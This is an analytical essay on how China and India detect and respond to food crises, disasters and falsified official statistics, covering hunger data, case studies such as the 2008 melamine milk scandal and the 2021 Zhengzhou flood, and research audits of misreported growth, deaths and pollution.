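The number of Indians who are undernourished, meaning they get too few calories, has nonetheless fallen fast, from 243.9 million in 2004–06 to 142.5 million in 2023–25. These are UN figures reported by Shagun (2026) in *Hunger declines, but still 100 million go hungry in India*, though the 100 million in the headline is the size of the fall, not the number still hungry. The UN agencies credit steady cereal harvests and the ration system, according to Rural Voice's *India Makes Progress on Hunger, but Healthy Diets Remain Out of Reach*.

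Child nutrition has improved much more slowly. India's National Family Health Survey for 2019–21 found 35.5 per cent of young children stunted and 19.3 per cent wasted (dangerously thin for their height). WFP and its partner agencies put the global wasting rate at 6.6 per cent in 2024. Five kilograms of grain a month supplies about 570 calories a day, which is a real help to an adult but does little for a baby whose mother is anaemic or who keeps getting diarrhoea from dirty water. The UN estimates that more than a third of Indians could not afford a healthy diet in 2025, down from 59.8 per cent in 2017.

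Outlook India's *India Ranks 100th In Global Hunger Index, Behind Bangladesh and Nepal* (2026) reports that India ranks 100th of 122 countries. The index is a poor guide to hunger in the everyday sense, because three of its four indicators describe the health of children under five. The Indian government has repeatedly rejected it on such grounds. The objection is partly fair as a criticism of the index's name, but the figures for thin and short children come largely from the government's own surveys.

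A free press did not prevent a gap in India's statistics. The government ran a large survey of household spending in 2017–18 but decided not to publish it, citing problems with data quality. A newspaper obtained the results, which showed that people were spending less than they had six years earlier. Officials still did not release the survey, and India had no new national figures on household consumption until the 2022–23 figures were published. Until then, FAO had to use a model to estimate hunger in the country.

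### What a long absence of famine can prove

China has had no large famine since 1962 and India none since 1943. How much this reveals about either country's ability to hear a warning depends on how often it needed one. Suppose that a shock big enough to cause a famine arrives with probability *s* each year, and that the government stops a share *r* of such shocks in time. Then

chance of no famine in *n* years = (1 − *s*(1 − *r*))^*n*

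Suppose a working warning chain stops 95 per cent of shocks and a broken one stops 20 per cent. These numbers and the two countries below are invented.

| | Chance of 40 years without famine, working chain | Chance of 40 years without famine, broken chain |
|---|---|---|
| Poor country, a shock every 10 years | 82% | 4% |
| Richer country, a shock every 200 years | 99% | 85% |

In the poor country, forty years without famine are about 23 times as likely if the chain works as if it doesn't, so they are strong evidence that it works. In the richer country, they are only 1.2 times as likely, so they are almost no evidence.

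India was a poor country for its first three or four decades after independence. Sen estimated that its food output per head had grown by at most half a per cent a year, and in 1983 it had fewer calories per head than Sudan or Ethiopia. Yet repeated droughts did not lead to mass famine. Something in India's system was therefore helping to prevent it, although the record alone can't show whether it was the newspapers, the relief codes, the railways or American grain.

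Since the early 1980s, Chinese families have held their own grain or been able to buy it, and the state has had grain stocks and foreign currency. Villages would still have food even if officials lied about the harvest as freely as they did in 1958, so good harvests and rising incomes can end famine without improving any step of the warning chain. When the harvest fell sharply between 1998 and 2003, large stocks and higher incomes protected people. The years from 1962 to 1978 are a little more informative, because China was still poor and grew no more grain per head than before the Great Leap Forward. But the party had cut the amount of grain it took from villages and begun to import wheat, which gave villages a margin for error whether or not anyone reported the truth.

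The same reasoning now applies to India, which has more grain per person than in 1980 and provides food rations to most of its people. Its recent decades without famine are therefore much weaker evidence than its early ones that its newspapers prevent famine. Both countries may soon face a new test. WHO's *UN report* (2026) warns that conflict in the Middle East has raised energy and fertiliser prices, and its hunger projections do not yet include the effects of El Niño, which often weakens the Indian monsoon.

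## Warnings that got through and warnings that did not in China since 1978

China's crises since 1978 are better evidence of whether its leaders hear bad news than its long absence of famine is, because investigators, reporters and demographers have worked out who knew about each crisis and when. The absence of famine tells us little about this.

### What the party changed after Mao

Nobody at Lushan could overrule Mao, and Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978, wanted to stop that from happening again. Under Deng the Politburo Standing Committee, a group of five to nine leaders, went back to making decisions together, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two five-year terms. Both changes addressed the fourth step of the warning chain, action, because colleagues could outvote a leader who ignored a warning, and he would have to leave office when his term limit was reached.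 In practice, Deng still had the final say on major questions, though he was never president or party leader. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012, is now in his third term, and the Standing Committee consists of his allies.

To detect and report problems better, the state rebuilt the statistics service that the purges of 1957 had stripped of staff. The National Bureau of Statistics has its own survey teams, which sample farms and households and answer to Beijing rather than to local governments. Local officials also supply figures, some of which researchers have shown to be false. The government can also withhold the bureau's findings. In August 2023 it stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate, which had reached a record 21.3 per cent. When publication resumed five months later, the rate excluded students.

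Xinhua still writes confidential bulletins for senior officials. A reporter who cannot publish a scandal can report it in these bulletins, bypassing the local officials responsible. Outsiders rarely see the bulletins, so it is hard to judge how frank they are today.

Petition offices, where citizens complain to a higher level of government about a lower one, date from the 1950s and grew after Mao's death. They too are supposed to improve reporting, but until 2013 Beijing ranked provinces by how many of their people came to the capital to complain, so local governments sent men to seize petitioners on the way. The sociologist Yu Jianrong found in about 2004 that only one petitioner in 500 had their problem solved. The offices still handle millions of complaints a year, and a new party department has overseen them since 2023.

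Commercial newspapers came closest to providing the fifth step, pressure from outside. From the 1990s many papers had to depend on sales and advertising, and some, such as Southern Weekend in Guangzhou, won readers by exposing corrupt local officials. There is much less of this reporting now. In 2017 the journalism scholar Zhang Zhi'an found only 175 investigative reporters nationwide, and in 2025 Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom. A few outlets, above all the business magazine Caixin, still do investigative reporting.

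The government also made it easier for outsiders to learn how many people a disaster had killed. The Week's *Fewer secrets* explains that Chinese reporters once had to wait for an official count, which was often too low. In September 2005 a government spokesman announced that death tolls from natural disasters were no longer state secrets, according to China Daily's *Natural disaster toll no longer state secret* (2005). The change did not cover industrial accidents, and RFE/RL pointed out that people who tried to obtain such figures without permission could still go to prison. Tan Zuoren, who was compiling a list of the schoolchildren killed in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, received a five-year sentence in 2010, officially for his writings about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The rules on disclosure have since become stricter on paper. The Ministry of Emergency Management's rules on disaster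 statistics, *自然灾害情况统计调查制度* (2024), require local governments to report casualties upwards every day until a disaster is under control, and to publish them promptly.

### Grain, 1998–2004

China's grain harvest fell from a record 512 million tonnes in 1998 to 431 million in 2003, according to Resilience's *Concerned over shortage, China subsidizes peasants to grow more grain*. Nobody hid the fall, and some of it was deliberate. State depots had bought so much grain in the late 1990s that they could sell it only at a loss. Just Food reported that the government wanted to run down these stocks and free land for crops that paid better. Grain prices also fell for about six years, so the market gave no sign of a shortage.

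The warning came from the state's own researchers. Xu, a senior official in the State Council's research centre, put the annual harvest at about 450 million tonnes and demand at 480 to 490 million in *Recent changes in grain policy and food security in China* (2004). Xu also reports that the statistics bureau surveyed 136,437 rural households and found that their grain stores averaged 235 kilograms per person by the end of March 2003, down from 493 kilograms earlier. That was still nearly a year's food. Prices jumped after the autumn harvest, which was the smallest since 1989.

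The leadership acted within months. Its first policy document of 2004 gave priority to farmers' incomes, and the government began to pay grain growers directly and to phase out the agricultural tax. *China's New Farm Subsidies* (Gale, Lohmar and Tuan, 2005) describes how the government publicized the payments widely so that farmers would know how much local officials owed them. The harvest recovered to 469 million tonnes in 2004 and 484 million in 2005.

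The new policy probably contributed little to that. The subsidies came to less than 2 per cent of the value of the crop, and Gale and colleagues think that high prices and good weather did more. Market prices rose by 40 to 50 per cent between 2003 and 2004, which was reason enough for farmers to plant more.

The warning was also unusually easy to give and to act on. A household lost nothing by telling an interviewer how much grain it had, whereas a village in 1959 could lose its food by doing so. President Hu Jintao and the premier, Wen Jiabao, had only just taken office, so they could change course without admitting a mistake of their own. Local officials with something to hide could still deceive national leaders. In 1998 officials in Nanling county, Anhui, filled an empty granary with borrowed grain before Wen's predecessor, Zhu Rongji, came to inspect it. The writers Chen Guidi and Wu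 Chuntao told the story in a book about the peasantry, which the party banned in 2004.

### Infant milk, 2008

Milk dealers in northern China had been watering down their milk and adding melamine, an industrial chemical. Melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, and the usual test for protein measures nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed. The melamine gave babies kidney stones. By 1 December 2008 the health ministry had confirmed 294,000 cases and six deaths, according to *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009).

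The worst offender was Sanlu, a dairy company in Shijiazhuang. Fonterra, a New Zealand firm, owned 43 per cent of it. Many people knew about the problem before the public did.

| Date | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | Sanlu, from parents' complaints | Went on selling the formula |
| June 2008 | Sanlu, from tests that found melamine | Told no authority |
| 30 June | The national food quality agency, from a mother's letter | Ordered no recall |
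| July | The health ministry, from an urgent report by Gansu province | Promised to investigate |
| July | Southern Weekend | Could not publish |
| 2 August | Sanlu's board and the city government | The board rejected a public recall, and the city told nobody above it |
| 14 August | New Zealand's embassy in Beijing | Waited about a fortnight to alert its own government |
| 9–10 September | The province, then the central government | Ordered an investigation |
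| 11 September | The public | Sanlu recalled the formula |

Zhao and Lim (2008) argue in *The Tainted Milk Formula Scandal* that the city kept quiet because it depended on Sanlu for jobs and tax revenue. City officials also blocked Fonterra's attempt to get a recall. Fonterra then went to the New Zealand government, which raised the matter with Beijing in September. At about the same time, a newspaper in Gansu reported that babies had fallen ill but did not name the brand. A reporter whose account appears in Global Voices' *China* (2008) was the first to print the name Sanlu.

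Beijing said it had learned of the problem only in September. That may be true of the top leaders, but a New York Times report, *Despite Warnings, China’s Regulators Failed to Stop Tainted Milk* (2008), showed that two national agencies had received clear warnings by July. The mother's letter was on the quality agency's website. Beijing had also exempted Sanlu from inspections because its brand was well known.

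The central government had weakened the press too. A list of 21 instructions to editors for the Beijing Olympics, which opened on 8 August, made food safety "off-limits", according to CPJ's *Tainted formula story crawls out of China*. Fu Jianfeng, an editor at Southern Weekend, wrote afterwards that he had known of a public health disaster but could only phone his friends to tell them not to buy the milk. In terms of Lorentzen's model, the central government cut the amount of reporting it allowed on food scandals almost to zero for the Olympics, and so lost a source of information about its own officials.

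The leaders acted quickly once the province's report reached Beijing. Sanlu's recall came the next day. Inspectors tested products from 109 companies and found melamine in those of 22. The mayor, the city's party secretary and the head of the national quality agency all lost their posts. But on 12 and 13 September the propaganda department told all Chinese media to print only Xinhua's articles about the milk, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China Tightens Grip on Media in Effort to Control Damage* (2008). By late November the courts had accepted no lawsuits from victims' families, as CECC's *Authorities Pressure Lawyers* reports. In 2010 a court sentenced Zhao Lianhai, a father who had organised other parents, to two and a half years in prison for disturbing social order.

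This scandal is a poor guide to others because Fonterra was involved. A dairy with only Chinese shareholders would have had no partner who could alert a foreign government, and the cover-up might well have lasted longer.

### The one-child policy, 1980–2015

In an open letter in September 1980, the party asked its members to have only one child and predicted that China could adopt a different policy in thirty years, when population growth had become less urgent. An earlier campaign for later marriages and fewer births had already helped to reduce fertility from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three by the end of the decade.

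Evidence that the limit was unnecessary built up early. From 1985 the government let most couples in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, have two children if they married late and spaced the births. Yicheng's population still grew more slowly than the country's between the 1982 and 2000 censuses. The 2000 census implied a national rate of 1.22 children per woman, far below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

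Officials raised that figure to 1.8. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) quotes a spokesman for the family planning commission, who said in 2007 that a rate of 1.2 would make the policy unnecessary. The adjustment was partly self-serving, but officials also had a good reason to distrust the census. Parents faced heavy fines for an extra child, so many hid children from the census-takers, and village cadres with birth targets helped them. Later estimates, based partly on school enrolment, mostly put the true rate at around 1.5 or 1.6. The policy had distorted the figures that might have shown it was no longer needed, much as procurement had distorted the harvest figures.

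In 2004 a group of demographers who advised the government proposed a gradual move to two children. *An Urgent Call to Immediately Scrap the One Child Policy* (2012), an open letter to the Politburo Standing Committee, went much further, but the official in charge of the policy said it would not end soon. A demographer quoted by China Digital Times believed that many senior people in the commission wanted change, but said "only China's top leadership has the final say".

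The main obstacle below the leadership was the commission, which both enforced the policy and advised on whether to keep it. It had half a million employees, according to Lee, and in 2012 local governments collected about 20 billion yuan in fines for extra births. The commission also took credit for preventing 400 million births. Its researchers got that number by assuming that, without birth control, fertility would have kept falling only as slowly as it did between 1950 and 1970. This credited the policy with the steep fall of the 1970s, before the policy existed. *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2026) also traces the major policy changes to demographic pressure, bureaucratic incentives and the dealings between demographers and policymakers.

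In March 2013 the government merged the family planning commission into the health ministry. That November it allowed couples to have two children if either parent was an only child, and from January 2016 it allowed all couples to have two. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016), in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, judge that the one-child policy ended at least a decade late. They blame some fellow academics, as well as politicians, for misinforming the government.

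The baby boom that officials had feared hardly happened. Births rose by about 2 million in 2016 but fell in 2017, and the birth rate in 2025 was less than half that of 2016, according to China Leadership Monitor. Ending the policy earlier might not have raised births for long either, since South Korea and Taiwan never had such a limit and also have very low fertility. The most certain harm from the delay was another decade of fines and forced abortions.

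### Zhengzhou, 2021

On 20 July 2021 the city of Zhengzhou, in Henan, received 624 millimetres of rain, nearly as much as it usually gets in a year. The flood there left 380 people dead or missing. In an interview, Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022), the State Council's investigators said the city's leaders had assumed that rain in northern China would never be very heavy, and had done little on 17 and 18 July, when they could have prepared. Forecasters issued five red alerts, the highest level, but the city declared its top emergency response only at 4.30 p.m. on the 20th, half an hour after the fifth alert. More than nine tenths of the victims in the hilly towns to the west had died or disappeared earlier that afternoon, between 1 and 3 p.m.

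Officials then hid many of the deaths. More than a week after the flood, the city had reported only 97 deaths to its superiors, according to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*. Provincial and central authorities pressed it several times for better figures. Bloomberg's *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood* (2022) reports that the official toll rose from 99 to 302 in three days, which led residents to ask what else the city was hiding. On 2 August the State Council announced an investigation.

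Its team read more than 90,000 documents, questioned people over 450 times and accepted petitions and tip-offs from the public. In January 2022 it reported that officials had concealed 139 deaths and disappearances at various stages. The city government had hidden 75, counties 49, and townships and urban subdistricts 15. In one town, officials had given a false cause for five deaths in a factory explosion and paid the families out of money meant for rebuilding. The party demoted Zhengzhou's party secretary and mayor, and Henan punished dozens of other officials.

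This was a real correction, but only of the death toll. The 2005 decision on death tolls probably helped, because it gave residents published figures to dispute. The red alerts had reached the people who could have closed the schools and the subway, but they had not acted. The investigators also blamed no one above the city level. They said that the State Council and the provincial leadership had given clear instructions in advance. The provincial government had itself taken part in the investigation. Ordinary reporters had less freedom, and the provincial branch of the party's youth league urged people to confront a BBC correspondent covering the flood.

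### Whose mistake was it?

Each delay had two parts, the time before the central leadership knew and the time it then took to act.

| | Before the leadership knew | Before it then acted |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | Little or none | A few months after prices rose |
| Infant milk | 39 days after the city knew | One day |
| One-child policy | Little or none | 11 years after the 2004 proposal |
| Zhengzhou deaths | Nearly two weeks for most of those concealed | Announced an investigation as the toll reached 302 |

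The figure for milk assumes that the ministries had not passed on what they heard in the summer. With that caveat, the cases suggest that Beijing quickly corrects local officials who hide things, once it wants to know, but takes much longer to correct its own mistakes. What happened in 2012 fits this pattern. Officials in Shaanxi forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy, and a photograph of her spread across the internet. Within weeks the authorities had apologised and punished several local officials, but the one-child policy those officials had been enforcing lasted another three years.

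Other cases fit less well. In March 2003 Sun Zhigang, a young designer, died after a beating in Guangzhou, where the police had detained him under a 1982 national rule on vagrants. A local newspaper, Southern Metropolis Daily, published the story in late April, and the State Council abolished the rule in June. So Beijing can drop a central policy within two months of a press report, at least when the policy is old and the current leaders have no stake in it. But the city held the story against the newspaper and jailed its general manager for corruption the next year.

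Local officials in rural Henan covered up an HIV epidemic for years. In the early 1990s the province had promoted the sale of blood plasma, and careless collection infected at least tens of thousands of villagers. Doctors were reporting infections by the middle of the decade, but the central government did not publicly admit the scale of the problem until 2001. Li Changchun, Henan's party secretary during the worst of it, joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2002 and took charge of propaganda.

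Whether a mistake is local or central therefore seems to matter less than whether admitting it would hurt someone who could block the admission. The 2004 grain reversal also fits this explanation, because new leaders were changing their predecessors' policy. SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 fit it in part, since local officials suppressed early news of both and Beijing later kept its zero-COVID policy long after most countries had reopened.

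Another possible explanation for why some warnings got through and others did not is the speed of the harm. Poisoned milk and floods injure people within months, whereas the one-child policy did its damage over decades. The collapse of rural health cover also took about twenty years to repair, and India's elected governments have been just as slow to deal with chronic hunger. But India's experience with birth control suggests that politics matters too. During the emergency of 1975–77, Indira Gandhi's government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure, and in March 1977 voters removed it from office. That campaign was much more sudden than China's, though, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of politics from the effect of speed.

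These examples are also a biased sample, because they all became public and so exclude any cover-up that succeeded. Caixin's *The Zhengzhou Disaster Cover-Up Spotlights a Longstanding Reflex* (2022) calls underreporting a "systemic practice among local authorities". Much of what is known about the milk and the flood comes from State Council investigators, who had a strong incentive to blame a city rather than a ministry. The cases therefore probably make the central government look better informed and more willing to correct mistakes than it usually is.

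These cases also include no close match for the Great Leap Forward, a policy that the serving leader had personally championed. Warning that such a policy is failing is now risky, because since 2016 members have faced punishment under party rules for "improperly discussing" the central leadership's major policies. They may still send objections upwards in private, as Peng Dehuai did in 1959.

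## Audits and experiments on what Chinese officials report

Researchers need more than known scandals to estimate how often Chinese officials mislead their superiors. They can compare what officials report with a measurement those officials do not control, such as a satellite image or a tax receipt. They can also send complaints to officials and record what happens. Researchers have done both in China, mostly in studies of economic growth, accidents and smog.

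### Ceilings on deaths, targets for growth

In 2004 the Chinese government gave each province yearly limits on accidental deaths. The economist Raymond Fisman explains in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017) that these "death ceilings" were supposed to make local officials take safety seriously. Exceeding a ceiling hurt an official's chances of promotion. Fisman and Yongxiang Wang (2017) compared provinces' reported deaths with their ceilings and found that the totals bunched just below the limit and dropped off sharply above it. Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so a province that honestly aimed for 500 deaths should sometimes end the year with 505. The simplest explanation is that officials left some deaths out of their reports, though some may have closed dangerous mines in December to stay under the limit.

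Growth targets produce a similar pattern. Very few provinces report growth just below their target and many report growth just above it, according to Good Authority's *Why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*. This is weaker evidence of lying, because a governor who is about to miss the target can raise actual growth by approving projects such as a new motorway.

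In *Juking the Stats*, the political scientist Jeremy Wallace tested whether Chinese officials exaggerated economic growth when doing so would help them most. Using yearly figures for 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, he subtracted growth in electricity use from reported GDP growth. Superiors paid much less attention to electricity figures, so officials had less reason to alter them. In years when a province changed its governor or party secretary, its reported GDP growth was about one percentage point higher, relative to growth in electricity use, than in other years. The result held after he allowed for industrial growth, income and the size of the service sector.

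Chinese leaders have long known that officials report false figures. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, smiled as he called GDP figures "man-made" when he ran Liaoning province, according to a leaked American cable quoted by Good Authority. In January 2017 Liaoning admitted that it had inflated its public revenue from 2011 to 2014. A year later Inner Mongolia admitted that about two fifths of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist.

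### How wrong are the national figures?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, added up the GDP of every province and got a total about 5 per cent higher than the national GDP. The two differ because the National Bureau of Statistics does not trust the provinces' figures and calculates national GDP separately, using censuses, customs records and other sources. Almost all of the gap was in industrial output and, on the spending side, in investment. The provinces' figures for consumption agreed with the national ones.

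The bureau might still not have corrected the provinces' figures enough. To check, Chen and colleagues used receipts from value-added tax, which local officials have little reason to exaggerate because most of the money goes to Beijing. Until about 2008 the bureau's corrections looked roughly right, but after that reported output grew faster than tax receipts. When they used the receipts to estimate the growth of industry, construction and trade, their figure for average growth between 2010 and 2016 was about 9.7 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, compared with the reported 11.5 per cent.

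In a comment published with the article, the economist David Dollar objected that China had changed its tax exemptions for exporters during the financial crisis, which could have reduced tax receipts without reducing output. A second method, predicting output from electricity use, rail freight and trade, put growth only 0.6 percentage points a year below the official rate. The results of the two methods differ mainly for 2010 and 2011. For 2012–16, both suggest that official growth was about one point too high. Dollar also noticed that the big coastal provinces had fairly sound figures, while ten provinces in the interior and the north-east accounted for much of the exaggeration.

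Other economists trust the national figures more. John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel (2015) compared Chinese GDP with other countries' records of their exports to China, which Chinese officials cannot alter, and found that GDP became much more informative after 2008. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2017) used satellite images of lights at night and concluded that China may even have understated its growth. These studies are hard to reconcile with the tax data. But even the most critical estimate implies far less exaggeration than in 1958, when the party announced nearly twice the real harvest. The bureau also knows in which direction provinces tend to misreport, and it has calculated provincial GDP itself, starting with the figures for 2019.

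Other autocracies also exaggerate their growth. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared countries' reported GDP with their night lights and found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP under autocracies than under democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so one whose economy grew by 2 per cent would typically report 2.7. Some growth produces little light, however, and although he allowed for many differences between countries, he cannot rule out that others explain the result. His best evidence concerns which figures are inflated. In a Harris School of Public Policy interview, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he says that autocracies do not inflate their trade figures, which their trading partners can check, but do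 inflate public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside can check.

### Why the number degrades

Superiors promote officials according to numbers that the officials themselves report, such as deaths, growth and, in 1958, grain. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, models this as a contest between two county leaders for one promotion. Each can raise reported growth by improving the economy or by making up part of the figure.

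In a simplified version, let *V* be the value to a leader of one more point of reported growth, *q* the chance that an inspector catches him, and *λ* the punishment for each false point. An inspector who catches him also subtracts the false points. Then

expected gain from one more false point = *V*(1 − *q*) − *qλ*

He keeps inventing growth until this gain no longer outweighs the effort of making the books agree. He has nothing to gain from inventing any growth once *q*, the chance of detection, reaches *V* ÷ (*V* + *λ*). If *V* is 10 and *λ* is 5, that threshold is two in three. For a more ambitious leader, with a *V* of 20 and the same *λ*, it is four in five. A leader does not need to be unusually dishonest to exaggerate, since reporting the truth may lose him the promotion to a rival who exaggerates.

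Nian then tested what happens when *q* rises. In 2005 the statistics bureau placed its own survey teams in 40 per cent of counties to collect data on prices, incomes and harvests. In 2009 it also told them to check local figures and report false ones directly to Beijing. Nian compared reported growth with night lights from 2005 to 2018, in counties with and without a team. After 2009, exaggeration fell by 0.58 percentage points more in the counties with teams, which is about 5 per cent of the growth they reported. Most of the teams grew out of ones that the government had assigned to randomly chosen counties in 1984, so the comparison is close to an experiment.

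Inspectors who answer to Beijing therefore reduce exaggeration, though the study does not show how much remained. They had less effect where leaders had more to gain from promotion. They also had less effect where local institutions were weak, perhaps because leaders there could win the inspectors over. County governments with inspection teams also put more effort into attracting business, and more new firms opened. Corruption did not fall, so checking one number did not make officials more honest about everything else.

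### Machines that measure smog

Machines can check some things far more often than inspectors can. After China declared a "war on pollution" in 2013, it built about 1,500 automatic stations that send air-quality readings straight to the central government. Cities switched to the new system on different days, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this to test, in 654 separate comparisons, whether reported pollution jumped on the day of the switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles less than a hundredth of a millimetre across, rose immediately by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

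The sudden rise of a third in recorded pollution came from the change in monitoring rather than from dirtier air. A new instrument can give different readings from an old one even if nobody cheats, but Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer and dirtier cities had under-reported more, which suggests that officials, rather than the equipment, caused the gap. People searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, so the old figures had misled residents as well as Beijing about how dirty the air was.

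Some officials responded to the new automatic monitors by cleaning the air, mainly nearby. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, found that pollution next to the monitors fell by 3.2 per cent compared with areas farther away. Other officials interfered with the equipment. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the samplers, and elsewhere a common trick was to spray water near the sensors.

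In 2016 the central government took the monitoring stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms directly and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that none would get too close to local leaders. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) argues that city governments got round this by giving the firms other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. According to the paper's slides, reported levels of finer particles (PM2.5) fell by 6 per cent after such a contract, but satellites detected no change. Regulators also took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a monitor. By a rough calculation, these arrangements cancelled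 between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's benefit in the cities that made them.

The economist Lin Yang, a co-author of the 2024 study, doubts parts of this. In a discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Yang (2026) points out that each satellite reading covers an area about 10 kilometres across, so it would miss a factory that moved from next to a monitor to a few kilometres away. She adds that a city might hire the firm simply because its staff were already there. Even if the contracts were bribes, she argues, cheating had become more expensive, since a city that used to tamper with its readings for nothing now had to pay someone. Her last point is the most important, and it fits the evidence better than the conclusion that the reform failed.

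Outright tampering also continued under the new system. In Linfen, in Shanxi province, officials and employees of one of the six firms blocked air inlets, sprayed sensors and blew air at them with electric fans, which lowered readings by 30 to 50 per cent. The authorities detained 16 people in 2018, and the former head of the city's environment bureau went to prison for two years. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) recommends that Beijing check the stations against satellites, mobile monitors, outside auditors and reports from residents, because fixed stations leave too many gaps.

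### Complaints about officials

Many warnings come as words rather than numbers. A villager who writes that the county has stolen his land tells his government something no sensor could, and someone has to decide whether to pass it on. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, studied these decisions using leaked emails from the propaganda department of one prefecture in south central China. Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 different online complaints and passed 590 of them on to the province.

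| Subject of the complaint | Recorded | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 (22%) |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 (38%) |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 (50%) |
| Everything else, such as roads, schools and smells | about 1,010 | about 434 (43%) |

(The article's text gives 31 per cent for the first group, but 17 out of 78 is 22 per cent.) The department left out the most damaging complaints rather than falsifying the ones it passed on, and omission is much harder to prove or punish. It was also 46 percentage points less likely to forward complaints that affected a group of people than complaints from one person or household, and less likely to forward angrier complaints than milder ones. A superior who wanted to know about large and serious problems would have wanted it to favour the group complaints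 and the angrier ones.

The study covered one prefecture, and Pan and Chen could not see what its officials told the province by telephone or in person. But in a random sample of 54 other prefectures, 83 per cent had leaders with the same career incentives. Most of the complaints remained on websites that the prefecture could not censor, so the province could have found them without the prefecture's help. Apparently it did not look, or did not act. By the end of 2016, the national campaign against corruption had brought down none of the prefecture's leaders.

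China's environment ministry receives hourly emissions data from 24,620 large industrial plants, and the public can see the data too. Even so, more than a third of the plants broke the limits in 2019. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports an eight-month field experiment on whether complaints lead to action on violations the ministry can already see. When a plant broke a limit, volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the firm, complained publicly on the social media site Weibo, or did nothing, depending on the group to which the plant had been randomly assigned.

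Private complaints reduced later violations by about 25 per cent. Public complaints with essentially the same wording reduced them by more than 60 per cent, and the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions fell by 12.2 per cent. The researchers also added ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the Weibo posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. Regulators were then 40 per cent more likely to reply and nearly 65 per cent more likely to inspect the plant, and they did not neglect other plants as a result.

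The regulators already had the pollution data, so they learned from the complaints only that people were watching. This is the strongest experimental evidence that the adversarial pressure in Sen's theory can work in China without elections. But the volunteers were using channels that Beijing encouraged, and asking local regulators to enforce a policy that Beijing had publicly adopted. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu posted requests for help to 2,103 county governments. About a third replied, and more did if the writer threatened to organise others or to tell the county's superiors. Neither threat would mean much to a central leader whose own policy was at fault, because he has no superiors and can treat organised protest as a crime.

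### Figures that disappear

A government can also stop publishing a number. China has done this many times, as when it suspended the youth unemployment rate in 2023. Chen and colleagues report that the statistics bureau restricted access to its survey of individual industrial firms after 2007, just before the national accounts seem to have become less accurate. The ministry that records cremations left them out of its figures for the last quarter of 2022, when COVID was spreading through the country after the zero-COVID policy ended. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data series, including some on land sales and foreign investment.

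Unlike falsifying a figure, withdrawing it from publication lets leaders still see the true one. The first four steps of the warning chain may still work, while the fifth fails because outsiders have nothing to cite. Withdrawal also makes later audits impossible. Until 2024 the finance ministry's procurement database showed nearly all government contracts since 2015, but now it shows only the last three years. Fisman and colleagues could trace the contracts between cities and monitoring firms only because they had copied the data earlier. Much of what researchers know about how Chinese officials report therefore comes from a more open period.

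### Comparable audits in India

Indian officials also report false numbers. The economist Abhijeet Singh (2020) retested pupils in Madhya Pradesh on questions from the state's assessment and found that the official results greatly overstated what the pupils had learned. In related research in Andhra Pradesh, tests on tablets gave more accurate results than tests on paper.

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster (2008) found a less encouraging result in an experiment in Rajasthan with government nurses who were often absent from their clinics. A charity gave the nurses machines that stamped the date and time, and the local health administration agreed to cut the pay of those who stayed away. Attendance rose sharply at first. The machines continued to record attendance accurately, but the administration stopped using the records and excused more and more absences. After 16 months,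 nurses with the machines came to work no more often than those without them.

Gujarat had the same problem with its pollution auditors as Chinese cities had with their monitors. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) persuaded the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The auditors were private rather than officials, and none of the three studies lets us compare honesty in India and China directly. But elections did not stop officials or auditors in India from supplying convenient figures, and the remedy was much like the one in China.

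### Dangers without a sensor

Independent measurement works well for smog because everyone agrees what a dust monitor should measure, and a machine can do it every hour. A modern government could similarly use satellites to estimate the area under crops and how well they are growing, so provincial leaders today could hardly persuade Beijing that the harvest had doubled.

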